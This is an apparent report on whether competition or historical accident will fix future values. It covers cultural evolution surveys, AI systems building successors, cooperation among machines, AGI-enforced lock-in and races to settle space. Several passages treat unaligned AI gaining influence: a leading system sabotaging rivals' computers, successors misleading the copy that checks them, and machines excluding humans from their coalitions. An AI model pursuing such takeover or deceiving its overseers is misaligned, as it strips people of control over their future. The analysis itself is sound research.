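History can affect how strongly groups compete. Vallinder describes Walter Scheidel's argument that the Industrial Revolution happened in Europe partly because no empire reunited the continent after Rome fell. Rival states had to compete, and a thinker persecuted in one could move to another. Joel Mokyr adds that Latin and a shared classical and Christian heritage let ideas cross borders. China was more often under a single government. If this is right, an early difference in political unity affected how strongly competition selected among later ideas.

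### Are values converging now?

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in different countries many of the same questions, so researchers can look for convergence directly. In *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses an analysis of 40 of these questions, answered by 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The analysis found that national values moved apart over that period.

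Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The gaps grew most on questions about individual freedom. The spread between countries' average answers rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Rich Western countries became much more permissive, while average views in Asia and Africa changed little.

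Across all 40 questions, the effect was much smaller. A country's distance from the global median rose by 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time. The divergence also slowed. Among 33 countries with surveys in each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the 2010s did not differ significantly from the 2000s.

Countries' values have converged within regions but diverged between them. The correlation between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round of surveys to 0.35 in the seventh. Many social scientists had expected growing wealth to make countries more alike. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, for example, argued that economic development moves people from valuing obedience towards valuing self-expression. Wealth is still the strongest predictor of which countries share values, but countries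 with similar religions also resemble each other, even after accounting for wealth and location.

The values of two societies can move further apart for a time and still end up the same. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half. If Hong Kong were following Canada's path with a delay, the gap would grow for a while and then close as Canada approached the top of the scale.

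Delay cannot explain every case. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis who did so rose from 32% to 49%. This fits the idea that development takes different countries in different directions, though Pakistan is much poorer than Australia and might change course later. Comparable surveys go back only to 1981, and forty years is a short record on which to decide.

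National averages can also hide convergence among some people within each country. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, people with more education were significantly closer to Americans in their values than people with less. Education did not bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India, and the researchers did not find the same pattern for income or social status.

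The study compares people with different amounts of schooling, so it can't prove that schooling changed them. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. If he is right, educated people are becoming alike because they learn from a common source, and the values they share depend on which societies built the first modern schools. If other societies had built them first, educated people might have converged just as much on different values.

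### Weak selection and drifting values

Hanson thinks the survey results are mildly good news, because he wants more variety than the world now has. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultural evolution keeps values adaptive only if cultures vary enough, and selection between them is strong enough, to keep up with changes in the environment and in the cultures themselves. By "adaptive" he means helping a culture last and spread, which this report calls fitness.

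Hanson writes that three hundred years ago, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived largely independently. War, famine and disease destroyed many that developed harmful norms, and the world's population took about a thousand years to double. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share much of one culture, and cultures hardly ever die. At the New Guinea rate, a world of 200 countries would lose about 20 of them every 25 years. Firms and technologies still face strong selection, but norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as those about marriage and family size, may be drifting away from what helps a society survive. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign of this drift.

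Hanson's "drift" covers two processes with different consequences for path dependence. One is a random walk, in which values wander because little pushes them back. Societies that began alike would end up with different values. The other is a return to human nature. Hanson suggests that harsh selection once pushed farmers away from the habits of foragers, and that rich, safe people are returning to them, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, religion and childbearing. That would lead societies with different histories to similar values. The surveys don't clearly fit either process, since the large changes in Western countries mostly went in one direction while average values in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

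Hanson also argues more convincingly about the conditions for selection than about its results. Fewer cultures die when there are fewer wars and famines, but selection can also work through copying, which requires no deaths and was by far the faster process in the calculation above. Hanson replies that people copy prestigious elites, and that what counts as prestigious is drifting too. This is plausible, since people imitate celebrities even in matters unrelated to the celebrities' success. But he does not measure how often societies now copy norms that help them compared with ones that harm them.

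Assadi reaches a similar conclusion from the speed of technical change. A practice that is advantageous at one level of technology may be useless at the next, so selection does not have time to spread it everywhere. In the table above, a norm that spreads only through extinctions goes from 10% of groups to 14% in a century. If new technology then favors a different norm, the first will have barely spread. Copying could spread a norm to every group in that time, which may be why Assadi thinks choice and imitation now matter more than selection. Countries can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. His example is heavy restrictions on nuclear power, though he grants that the example is controversial.

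### If change slows down

Assadi expects selection to become strong again if technology stops changing. The same practices would stay advantageous for long enough to spread, and once dominant they might stay dominant indefinitely. He adds that income per person can't grow forever from fixed resources. If population kept growing after income stopped, most people would return to bare subsistence and could no longer afford values that cost them much. The disadvantages of such values would also have longer to add up. Hanson points out in *Long Views Are Competitive* that a firm with slightly higher costs will probably survive the next year but may not survive for decades.

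In Hanson's account, slower change would remove only one of the obstacles. A peaceful, wealthy world with a single elite culture would still have little variety, and few cultures would die out, so selection would come mainly from differences in birth rates. He expects population and the economy to peak and decline, innovation to stop, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and Haredi Jews, to take over within a few centuries. Those groups might then become rich and peaceful too, and their cultures might begin to drift.

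Hanson says these groups have doubled about every twenty years. If a group of one million continued at that rate, it would pass eight billion after thirteen doublings, or 260 years. However, Vallinder cites a 2022 assessment by Juniewicz that growth may be slowing for some such groups. Growth also depends on how many children stay in the group. If every couple raises six children who all stay and become parents, the group triples each generation. If a third of the children leave, it only doubles, and if two-thirds leave, it stops growing. Selection would therefore favour isolation or strong loyalty as well as large families.

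Hanson also predicts, in *On Evolved Values*, that continued selection will eventually lead people's descendants to know that what they value is having more descendants. If a government or a mob controlled who could reproduce, these descendants would learn to please it, but only so that they could have more descendants. He later added that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction also serves other values, though such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain.

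His argument for a single final value assumes that conditions keep changing. People who consciously want descendants can work out how to have them in a new environment, where people who follow an old rule may fail. This advantage would shrink if the world stopped changing. A sect whose members have large families out of obedience to scripture could then do as well as people who want descendants for their own sake. Selection would still favour high fertility, but the other values that survived with it could depend on which fertile groups existed when change slowed down.

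## Many AI systems that design their successors

AI systems may have much more control over their successors' values than parents, who can teach their children but can't ensure that they keep the same values. A system can run as many identical copies, and one that helps to build the next generation can influence its successors' values. If systems can do this easily and reliably, competition may stop affecting values. Otherwise selection will continue, perhaps much faster than among people, because copying a program takes minutes rather than the decades needed to raise a child.

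Natural selection requires only that systems differ, pass on their differences and succeed at different rates. In the simulated markets described earlier, it changed the habits of language models within 25 rounds. Some researchers doubt that it is a good guide to AI. *The Selfish Machine*, citing Zador and LeCun (2019), describes the argument that humans crave dominance because they evolved, and that machines need not crave it because people design them. This is reasonable for a system that its makers design once and then control.

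### The forecast of convergence

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates everything people care about. He thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* made the worry into a general account of competition. (Moloch is a false god in the Bible. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* traces the modern use of the name through Alexander to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.)

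Alexander's argument begins with rivals that compete for one thing, such as market share, but also value other things, such as leisure or honesty. One of them discovers it can gain market share by giving up some leisure. Rivals that do the same prosper, and the rest die out. Once all the survivors have made this sacrifice, nobody is ahead and everyone is worse off. They are then tempted to make another sacrifice, and the process repeats until they have nothing left to give up.

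Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, argues that technology makes more of these sacrifices possible. People keep many traits because their bodies and surroundings leave them no choice. As technology loosens those constraints, anyone who sheds the traits may overtake those who keep them. Sotala compares the process to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that outcompeted its ancestors in a test tube. The test tube supplied what the strands needed for copying, so those that lost the parts they no longer needed multiplied faster.

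Digital agents would have few constraints of this kind. Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) discusses a scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which billions or trillions of agents compete under Malthusian conditions, where their numbers grow until each has barely enough to survive. Suppose one agent in a million spent nothing on music while the others spent 1% of their growth on it. By the earlier calculation, its descendants would make up 99% of the population after about 1,840 generations, or five years at one generation a day.

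The arithmetic is right, but the forecast assumes that music brings no competitive benefit, that nothing interrupts the competition, and that agents who love music have to spend resources on it while they are still competing. Real sacrifices also tend to stop bringing a competitive benefit at some point. The managers who came to value output over profit made themselves poorer, but selection stopped at a moderate bias toward output because a stronger bias earned less.

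### Copying the winner

An AI system that loves music could instead behave exactly like its rival and start playing once the competition was over. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano applies this idea to the question of who ends up with the universe's resources. He supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not want what people want, controls the other 1%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, there are 100 equal players. By symmetry, each can expect 1% of the total, so humans together can expect 99%.

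Christiano credits this symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor. It resembles a classic proof in game theory that the second player in some games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

If the assumption holds, each value system keeps its initial share on average, but chance could still eliminate most of them, as it can with neutral types in a finite population. Similarly, each player in a fair lottery with 100 players has an expected share of 1%, even though one player wins everything.

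The argument works only for agents willing to wait. Some people want most of what they value, such as music, now, and the resources they spend on it can't be used to gain influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for agents who care more about the distant future. After the impatient have spent their share, the patient ones still compete on equal terms. But people might decide, after careful thought, that they care about the distant future much more than they do today, and by then they could have lost most of their influence over it.

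Copying may also be harder than it sounds. A machine that wants paperclips has a plan for making paperclips, which is of no direct use to rivals with other goals. They would have to adapt it into a plan for gaining influence that they could later use for any purpose. Some advantages would be lost in the process, such as the one that the output-loving managers gained by showing that they wanted output.

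### The price of a faithful successor

An agent that postpones pursuing what it values must make sure that it, or whatever replaces it, will still want the same thing later. Some people already give to charity while they are young because they fear losing the wish to give, and some devout people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. Colonies and mercenaries have turned on the countries that founded or hired them. An agent that is content with almost any powerful successor doesn't need such precautions, so it can expand faster.

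In a simple model, an AI system has enough resources to build 20 successors in each generation. If it doesn't check them, 30% have values different from its own. Each round of checking uses the resources for one successor and corrects 90% of the remaining failures.

| Rounds of checking | Successors built | Share with the same values | Number with the same values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 70% | 14.0 |
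| 1 | 19 | 97% | 18.4 |
| 2 | 18 | 99.7% | 17.9 |
| 3 | 17 | 99.97% | 17.0 |

The value system spreads fastest with one round of checking. If two lineages started out equal in number, one that checks once would outnumber one that checks twice by 99 to 1 after about 173 generations. Selection therefore favours a middling level of successor fidelity, meaning how closely an agent's successors share its values. But even at 97% fidelity, half of the original system's descendants will have other values after 23 generations if the unfaithful successors grow as fast as the others. Some of those new values may compete better than the old ones, so selection always has new variation to act on.

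Suppose the population also includes an agent that would be happy with almost any capable successor. Most changes of values leave this broad attitude intact, so assume that only 5% of the agent's unchecked successors lack it. Without any checking, the agent leaves 19 successors that share its attitude, while its more demanding rival leaves 18.4. It would outnumber that rival by 99 to 1 after about 150 generations. But if unchecked successors lost the attitude as often as they lose other values, the tolerant agent would leave only 14 and die out. Selection therefore favours values broad enough to survive without checking, and an agent's indifference to its successors is not enough by itself.

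If checking takes a hundredth of the resources, the demanding agent does best with three rounds, leaving 19.964 successors, and the tolerant one does best with two, leaving 19.970. The takeover then needs about 15,300 generations instead of 150. In a January 2026 essay, Beren Millidge writes that training a successor commonly takes three to six months today. At that speed, the takeover would last roughly 3,800 to 7,600 years instead of 40 to 75. Decoupling is therefore a matter of degree. Reducing the resources needed for checking doesn't stop selection among values, but it can slow selection enough that other things decide the outcome.

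Checking that a successor has the same goals would take very little effort if an AI system kept its goals in a separate component, because it could copy that component unchanged while it improved the rest. In today's systems, however, goals are spread through large networks in a form that nobody fully understands. Even a separate component labelled "goals" might have different effects once the rest of the system changed. And even if a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, as some argue, some of these minds might be harder to build or to copy faithfully than others.

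Digital minds don't age, and others can inspect their code, so they avoid some of the things that change values in human societies. But biology is probably not the only cause of such change. The governments that work hardest to make citizens think alike do not run the most powerful countries, though this is weak evidence because countries differ in many other ways. AI systems could also redesign themselves far more radically than people can, which would make the new systems harder to check.

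The best level of fidelity depends on what there is to gain. If all resources already have owners, an agent may lose little by spending a month on checking. If a new type of processor opens up opportunities that double every ten months, a month's delay leaves the agent with about 7% less than it could have had. Checking is also harder then, because the technology is unfamiliar. Values might therefore change quickly during periods of discovery and slowly afterwards.

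This is a problem for plans in which AI systems loyal to humanity first compete as hard as any rival and serve human purposes later. Human values would have to survive a very long series of redesigns, under pressure to spend less on preserving them. But the same pressure would weaken an AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips, since it would also have to spend resources on keeping its successors faithful to that goal.

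### What ancient traits can prove

Continued selection could still leave many stable equilibria, and history would determine which one occurs. The ancient traits that living animals have kept, mentioned at the start, seem to be evidence for this.

But a trait can also last because it is the best one available, because it makes too little difference for selection to act on, or because evolution has never found a better alternative. In the vertebrate eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. Octopus eyes have no such blind spot. A fish with an octopus-style retina would presumably see just as well however many other fish had one, so the old design doesn't persist because other fish have it. More likely, it persists because rewiring the eye would take many changes at once, and eyes at the intermediate stages would work less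 well. Like the bacteria stuck on the lower of two peaks, this is a case of slow search rather than a stable equilibrium between agents, however long the competition has lasted.

Adding carriers of the alternative trait to the population would distinguish these explanations. If a few carriers are enough for the trait to spread, the population had not found it before, whereas if it spreads only above some threshold, both traits are stable. Nobody can run this experiment on the vertebrate eye, but researchers have run it on conventions among people and among language models, and often found a threshold. Those experiments, along with the many norms that repeated interactions can sustain, are much better evidence for several equilibria than ancient anatomy is.

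The distinction matters for AI because designers can search in ways that evolution can't. They can change many parts of a system at once and test the result before building it, so they could leave a local peak where a lineage changing by small mutations would stay forever. If ancient traits survive mainly because search is slow, they are a poor guide to which traits AI systems will keep.

Better design doesn't help in the same way with a convention, because an agent that redesigns itself doesn't change the others. To leave a bad convention, AI systems would have to agree to switch together. They may be good at this, in which case they could escape conventions that are worse for everyone. History would then matter mostly where some agents would refuse to switch because the possible outcomes favour different agents, or where no one could enforce the agreement.

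### Cooperation among machines

In the December 2025 talk where he pointed to the variety of plankton, Millidge also argued that human kindness came from competition, because a group that cooperates is stronger than individuals who fight one another. Such a group needs ways to stop cheating. On his account, friendship supports reciprocity, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist large differences in power. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, so he thinks societies of AI systems might develop something similar.

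Like Alexander, Millidge forecasts convergence, but with a happier result. They disagree about slack, the freedom to survive without being maximally efficient. Alexander thinks slack preserves values that competition would otherwise destroy. Millidge thinks slack mostly lets values drift at random, and that most random changes lead away from anything people care about.

He lists six conditions under which competition produces cooperative values.

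| Condition | Why it matters | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | a coalition can restrain any one member | one system may pull far ahead |
| Positive-sum dealings | both sides gain from trade | single-minded goals may leave little to trade |
| Possible cheating | many values exist to deter it | systems may read one another's minds, which would rule it out |
| Memory and reputation | cheats suffer for it later | longer memories would strengthen this |
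| Good communication | large groups can reach agreements | direct exchange of internal states would strengthen this |
| Limited computation | agents rely on simple rules, such as not stealing | powerful systems may work out each case separately |

Some of these changes would increase cooperation but remove the values that came with it. If no machine could lie, none would need to value honesty. Machines that calculated exactly when to cheat might find that cheating never benefited them and so never cheat, but they would have no rule against it. One commenter on the talk thinks this would not take superintelligence, because ordinary people already drop habits as soon as those habits stop being useful.

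Agents might also merge. Suppose one machine wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the first has 99% of the bargaining power. A second commenter suggests they could combine into a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, which both might prefer to fighting. Competition between them would end, and the merged values would preserve the balance of power at the time of the deal. Millidge expects large merged minds to need values broad enough to attract members, and he compares this to how liberal societies grew.

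Equal power is probably the most important of the six conditions. A leader can be stronger than any single rival without being stronger than all of them together. For example, a leader might be six months ahead of ten equal rivals. If capabilities double every six months, it is twice as strong as each rival, and any three of them together could stop it. If capabilities double every month, it is 64 times as strong as each rival and could defeat all ten at once.

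In his essay, Millidge leans weakly towards the slower case. Each equal gain in AI seems to need larger inputs than the last, training runs take months, and so does acquiring computer chips. He also expects rivals to form coalitions against whoever is ahead, as people do in multiplayer strategy games, though he warns against being confident in such predictions. A leader might still win early, for example by sabotaging its rivals' computers.

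If one system did win, it would become what writers on AI call a singleton, an agent with no effective rivals. The world would then have a single dominant value system, but this would not be convergence, because winning the race requires speed, and the fastest system's values could depend on a decision made in one company's training run.

### Would the cooperation include people?

Even if many AI systems learn to cooperate, they might leave humans out of their coalition. A commenter on Millidge's talk points out that evolution produced goodness among humans of similar power, and that what humans have done to other species "is not encouraging". This objection relies on Millidge's own first condition. People restrain one another partly because any of them may need allies, but chickens cannot join a coalition against farmers. If the power gap between machines and people became as large as the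 gap between people and chickens, machines might apply their norms of fairness only to other machines.

Another commenter compares machine societies to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. These traits make corporations useful to people, but the commenter does not care about corporations for their own sake and thinks a world containing only them would be dead. A third commenter doubts that AI systems would share the drives behind human cooperation, since evolution could have made social animals whose instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Competition might reliably produce some form of cooperation while history determines what that cooperation feels like and whom it includes.

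Millidge accepts much of this. He replies that competition can produce goodness but does not always do so, and that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans. He suggests aligning as many systems as possible, giving them overlapping values, and eventually connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part.

The first suggestion relies on path dependence. Human societies have criminals but mostly remain peaceful because enough other people are willing to stop them. Millidge thinks a mostly aligned population of AI systems could stop a rogue one in the same way, provided that attacking is not much easier than defending. This would work only while most of the systems stayed aligned. He worries that AI systems will keep learning from one another, and that even random changes of opinion would mostly lead away from what humans want. A good starting mix has a lasting benefit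 only if something corrects small departures from it.

### The designs that nobody builds

The argument so far has treated every possible AI system as a potential competitor, but in 2026 most designs are never tried. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, and weaker developers often borrow those companies' methods or train on their models' output. If equally intelligent agents were drawn at random from all possible designs and competed for scarce resources, ruthless ones would probably win, but some of the designs that might win such a contest are never tried.

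The first AI system to surpass people in every respect may therefore be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT. Its goals would then come largely from its training, whether or not its makers intended them, and only slightly from competition among all possible minds. Other systems with the same ancestor would probably resemble it. As with Lenski's bacteria, their agreement would be only weak evidence that competition favours what they agree on.

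This is a good reason to expect early choices to matter at first, but a much weaker reason to expect them to matter forever, because it depends on searching for new designs remaining expensive. The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. The usual reply is that weaker models don't matter while much stronger ones exist, but the stronger ones could explore new designs once they take over the research. People could also start an open contest by releasing agents that spread like viruses, or by giving money to systems that keep learning on their own. A more competitive design would then have to appear only once, since copying it would be easy. The populations of bacteria stayed different partly because they lived in sealed flasks, and AI systems on the internet are not isolated from each other in that way.

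### Fixing values on purpose

People or machines might also use AI to stop values from changing. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that past rulers could not do this because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might remove all three limits.

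MacAskill's main example is a constitution enforced by an AGI. A dominant government trains the AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The government then gives the AGI control over the police and the military, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working versions learn and change, an original copy checks whether they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US constitution means. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's machines.

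In the model above, 97% fidelity meant that half of the descendants had lost the original values after 23 generations. Small errors can't add up like this if each generation has to match the original copy, and not merely its own parents. But the original would have to judge systems far more capable than itself, and they might be able to mislead it.

Immortality would work more simply. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A regime could also design its citizens to support it, so that it would not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, parents who could choose their children's opinions might end moral progress by accident, if that progress comes partly from new generations not fully inheriting their parents' opinions. Adults could also edit themselves, for instance by making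 their faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might push many people to do so.

Temporary control can become permanent if it provides the means to extend itself. A government that is sure of ten years in power might use them to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For control to last forever, the risk of losing power must fall from one stage to the next, even if each stage is twice as long as the last. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the chance of lasting a million years is about 17%, and it keeps falling after that. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with every stage, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

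All these methods preserve values only if preserving them doesn't put the regime at a competitive disadvantage. A state that refuses to change its constitution may lose to one that adapts, and a lineage that insists on perfect copies may lose to one that checks less. MacAskill answers that competition may end. One power could dominate the world, or defence could become so much easier than attack that no state could conquer another. If inventors eventually discovered everything, new technology would also stop upsetting the balance of power. Even a world government would contain departments, companies and programs that competed for influence, and it might decay if it suppressed all such competition. But it could also use its power to decide which competitors survived.

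MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far outcomes spread around their average, so removing a third of it narrows the spread by only about 18%. If the future's value has a standard deviation of 30 points on some scale today, it would still have one of about 24.5 points at the end of the century. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity, so those other causes would account for more than a sixth of the total variance.

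MacAskill does not want people to use this influence to impose a particular ideal. In *Better Futures* (2025), the series that contains the essay, he argues for what he calls viatopia, a society in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make the largest decisions after careful thought. Such a society would have to limit competition among its members while it was deciding. Otherwise the views that spread fastest could crowd out the rest before anyone had chosen.

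## A race to settle space

A society can restrain its members more easily while they all live on one planet. Nothing travels faster than light, so once some leave for other stars, anyone who wants to stop them may be unable to catch up. Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that competition among such travellers would eventually leave one way of life at the edge of settled space, whatever the first settlers had wanted.

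### Life at the frontier

In Hanson's model, technology has stopped improving, and nearly all useful resources lie at "oases", such as stars. A "seed", a probe that can build a colony from local materials, lands at an oasis, grows, and launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis. Colonists differ in what they value, pass their values on, and are free to act on them.

At each stop, colonists choose how long to grow before launching, and how fast, how tough and how far-travelling to make their seeds. The expected number of seeds that survive the trip is

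G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered for launching, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If G is above 1 at the very front, some colonists can launch a little earlier or aim a little farther. They lose more seeds but still replace themselves, and they pull ahead. This continues until G falls to 1, so that on average only one of all the seeds from an oasis founds a new colony.

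Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those remaining fail every 5 light-years (a light-year is the distance light travels in a year). The table gives invented figures for a colony whose growth gradually slows.

| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years in flight | Average speed (light = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 10 light-years | 20 | 0.25 |
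| 50 | 1,024 | 50 light-years | 100 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 16,384 | 70 light-years | 140 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 65,536 | 80 light-years | 160 | 0.22 |

Of these four strategies, launching after 50 years wins. Hanson shows more generally that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the front don't launch until local growth has begun to slow. They also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. Halving the risk per light-year would cut the number of seeds needed for a 50-light-year trip from 1,024 to 32, so a colony would use up to 32 times as many resources on each tougher seed.

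A colony that spent half its launch budget on something else would send 512 seeds, reach 45 light-years and average 0.321. By the time the leaders had crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, its descendants would be about 3,600 light-years behind, among oases that others had already taken. A colony that diverted 1% would be about 48 light-years behind, which is less than one hop. Selection at the frontier therefore removes small diversions far more slowly than large ones.

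Colonists might prefer to agree on a slower pace. In a March 1998 email, Hanson explained that they would struggle to enforce it because the resources needed to catch anyone who gets ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In the example above, every 5 light-years added to a single flight doubles the number of seeds needed.

As in a lake with one scarce nutrient, the same strategy wins however the race begins, because a single quantity, sustainable speed, determines who gets the next oasis. The best strategy still depends on the surroundings. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expects colonists outside the galaxy to stay longer at each oasis and fly more slowly, because oases are probably sparser there. He gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

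### What the frontier leaves behind

Most of settled space would eventually lie far behind the frontier. In the 1998 paper, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and ignore projects that pay off slowly, such as capturing most of a star's light. (He suggested that such a wave might once have passed our own solar system.)

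The outcome changes if a few colonists stay. They could develop the abandoned oases and repopulate the region, and later arrivals would need too many resources to conquer them. The population of the interior would then depend on which frontier colonists had left settlers behind. Suppose type A makes up 90% of the frontier but leaves permanent settlers at one oasis in 1,000, while type B makes up 10% and leaves them at one in 20. Type B then founds about 85% of the lasting settlements.

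Competition for the front selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind, as the 1% diversion showed, so Hanson expects the settlers' behaviour to be somewhat arbitrary. The frontier could therefore converge while the interior kept differences that arose by accident. Selection also differs between the two, because colonists at the front gain nothing by caring what happens to an oasis after they leave, whereas settlers have to defend it and live on what remains. Hanson thinks selection might eventually favour some kinds of settler over others, but he did not model this.

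The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would act only at the borders between competing regions and might leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson replied that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model.

### Equal speed with different aims

Colonists who behave alike at the frontier may still want different things. On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can behave like the Locusts until no new galaxies are within reach, then start creating happy lives. Their probes need only a few extra instructions to do this. If those instructions slowed the probes by a trillionth, they would be a hundredth of a light-year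 behind after 10 billion light-years.

In an endless universe, even that delay would eventually lose them nearly everything. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before then. A commenter who appears to be Hanson agreed that patient colonists could do this, but said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

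The probes must also copy their instructions faithfully. With hops of 50 light-years, crossing 100,000 light-years takes 2,000 generations. For half the lineages to keep their original values over that distance, at most about one copy in 2,900 can be faulty. Shulman expects digital error correction to do far better, though it would not stop colonists from changing their values on purpose.

If probes could fly farther in a single trip, settlement would take fewer generations and there would be less selection. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) cites earlier work showing that a small fraction of one solar system could supply probes for every reachable galaxy. Hanson's 2008 chapter, by contrast, assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross even a million light-years in one trip. If Sandberg is right, there may be too few generations for much selection at the frontier, and the values of whoever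 launches first could spread almost unchanged.

### Agents that want to burn

Shulman's colonists can match their rivals without using up much that they value. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith considers rivals they could match only by using up nearly everything they value. These "locust-like" agents value growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake, and might burn a whole galaxy just to reach the next one 1% faster.

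If the next galaxy is 10 million light-years away, a settler travelling at 90% of the speed of light takes about 11.1 million years to get there. Locusts who go 1% faster arrive about 110,000 years earlier, with plenty of time to claim it. A settler who wants to make paperclips could match their speed by burning a galaxy too, but would then have nothing left to make them from. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because the settler can't copy the locusts' strategy and still make paperclips.

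Wasteful races can also occur between agents who do want to use what they win. Suppose a paperclip maker and a staple maker compete for ten galaxies. At equal speeds they get five each, but a maker that burns 40% of every galaxy as fuel can outrun a rival that burns nothing.

| | Paperclip maker keeps | Staple maker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither burns | 5 | 5 |
| Only the paperclip maker burns | 6 | 0 |
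| Both burn | 3 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both would gain from an enforceable agreement not to burn. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced agents could make such agreements. But locusts would gain nothing from this one, because they want to burn. He compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a program that always defects.

Another kind of bargain might still be possible if the paperclip maker could force a tie by burning everything as well. Locusts who care only about how many galaxies they consume would then expect to get five, so they should accept seven in exchange for leaving three alone. The deal would fail if they valued speed itself, if nobody could enforce it, or if the paperclip maker couldn't keep up. Even if it worked, the locusts would get most of the galaxies, so competition would still have favoured their values.

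Physics may limit how much speed a civilisation can gain by burning more of a galaxy. Sandberg assumes that a civilisation turns a fraction f of its launch material into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy. The probes then travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Burning 80% of the material gives 98% of light speed, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. A probe already travelling at 99.5% of light speed can't go 1% faster, however much material the civilisation burns. Collisions with gas and dust also limit speed. Sandberg estimates that they would heat a cube-shaped probe one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed.

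Once everyone travels at the speed limit, extra resources can still be used to build more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. Locusts might therefore burn galaxies to improve their odds. He concludes that fast settlement doesn't have to waste significant resources, but that early conflicts or bad rules could still cause massive losses.

A group can also lose a race by setting out too soon. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years by the same method, but it arrives after 214 years by first gathering resources nearby.

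Carlsmith questions whether competition has a single winner. He doesn't think competitiveness forms one scale, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. The winner can also depend on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. In space, reckless expanders might outrun heavily armed settlers, who might conquer peaceful ones, who might outlast the expanders by saving their resources. This doubt applies more to the interior, where several abilities matter, than to a frontier where only speed does. He also admits that he chose locusts because they are an especially hard case, and that the actual search over possible rivals may never produce them.

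### Can settlers keep what they claim?

If defence is much easier than attack, locusts can't take a galaxy that others already hold. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks defence is about 80% likely to be this strong, and estimates that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. That figure follows if locusts take nothing when defence is strong and everything when it isn't. But a strong defence protects only galaxies that are already settled. If locusts won half of the unclaimed galaxies in the race, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. The same commenter lists the race as a separate danger because it could put people who stop to reflect at a disadvantage.

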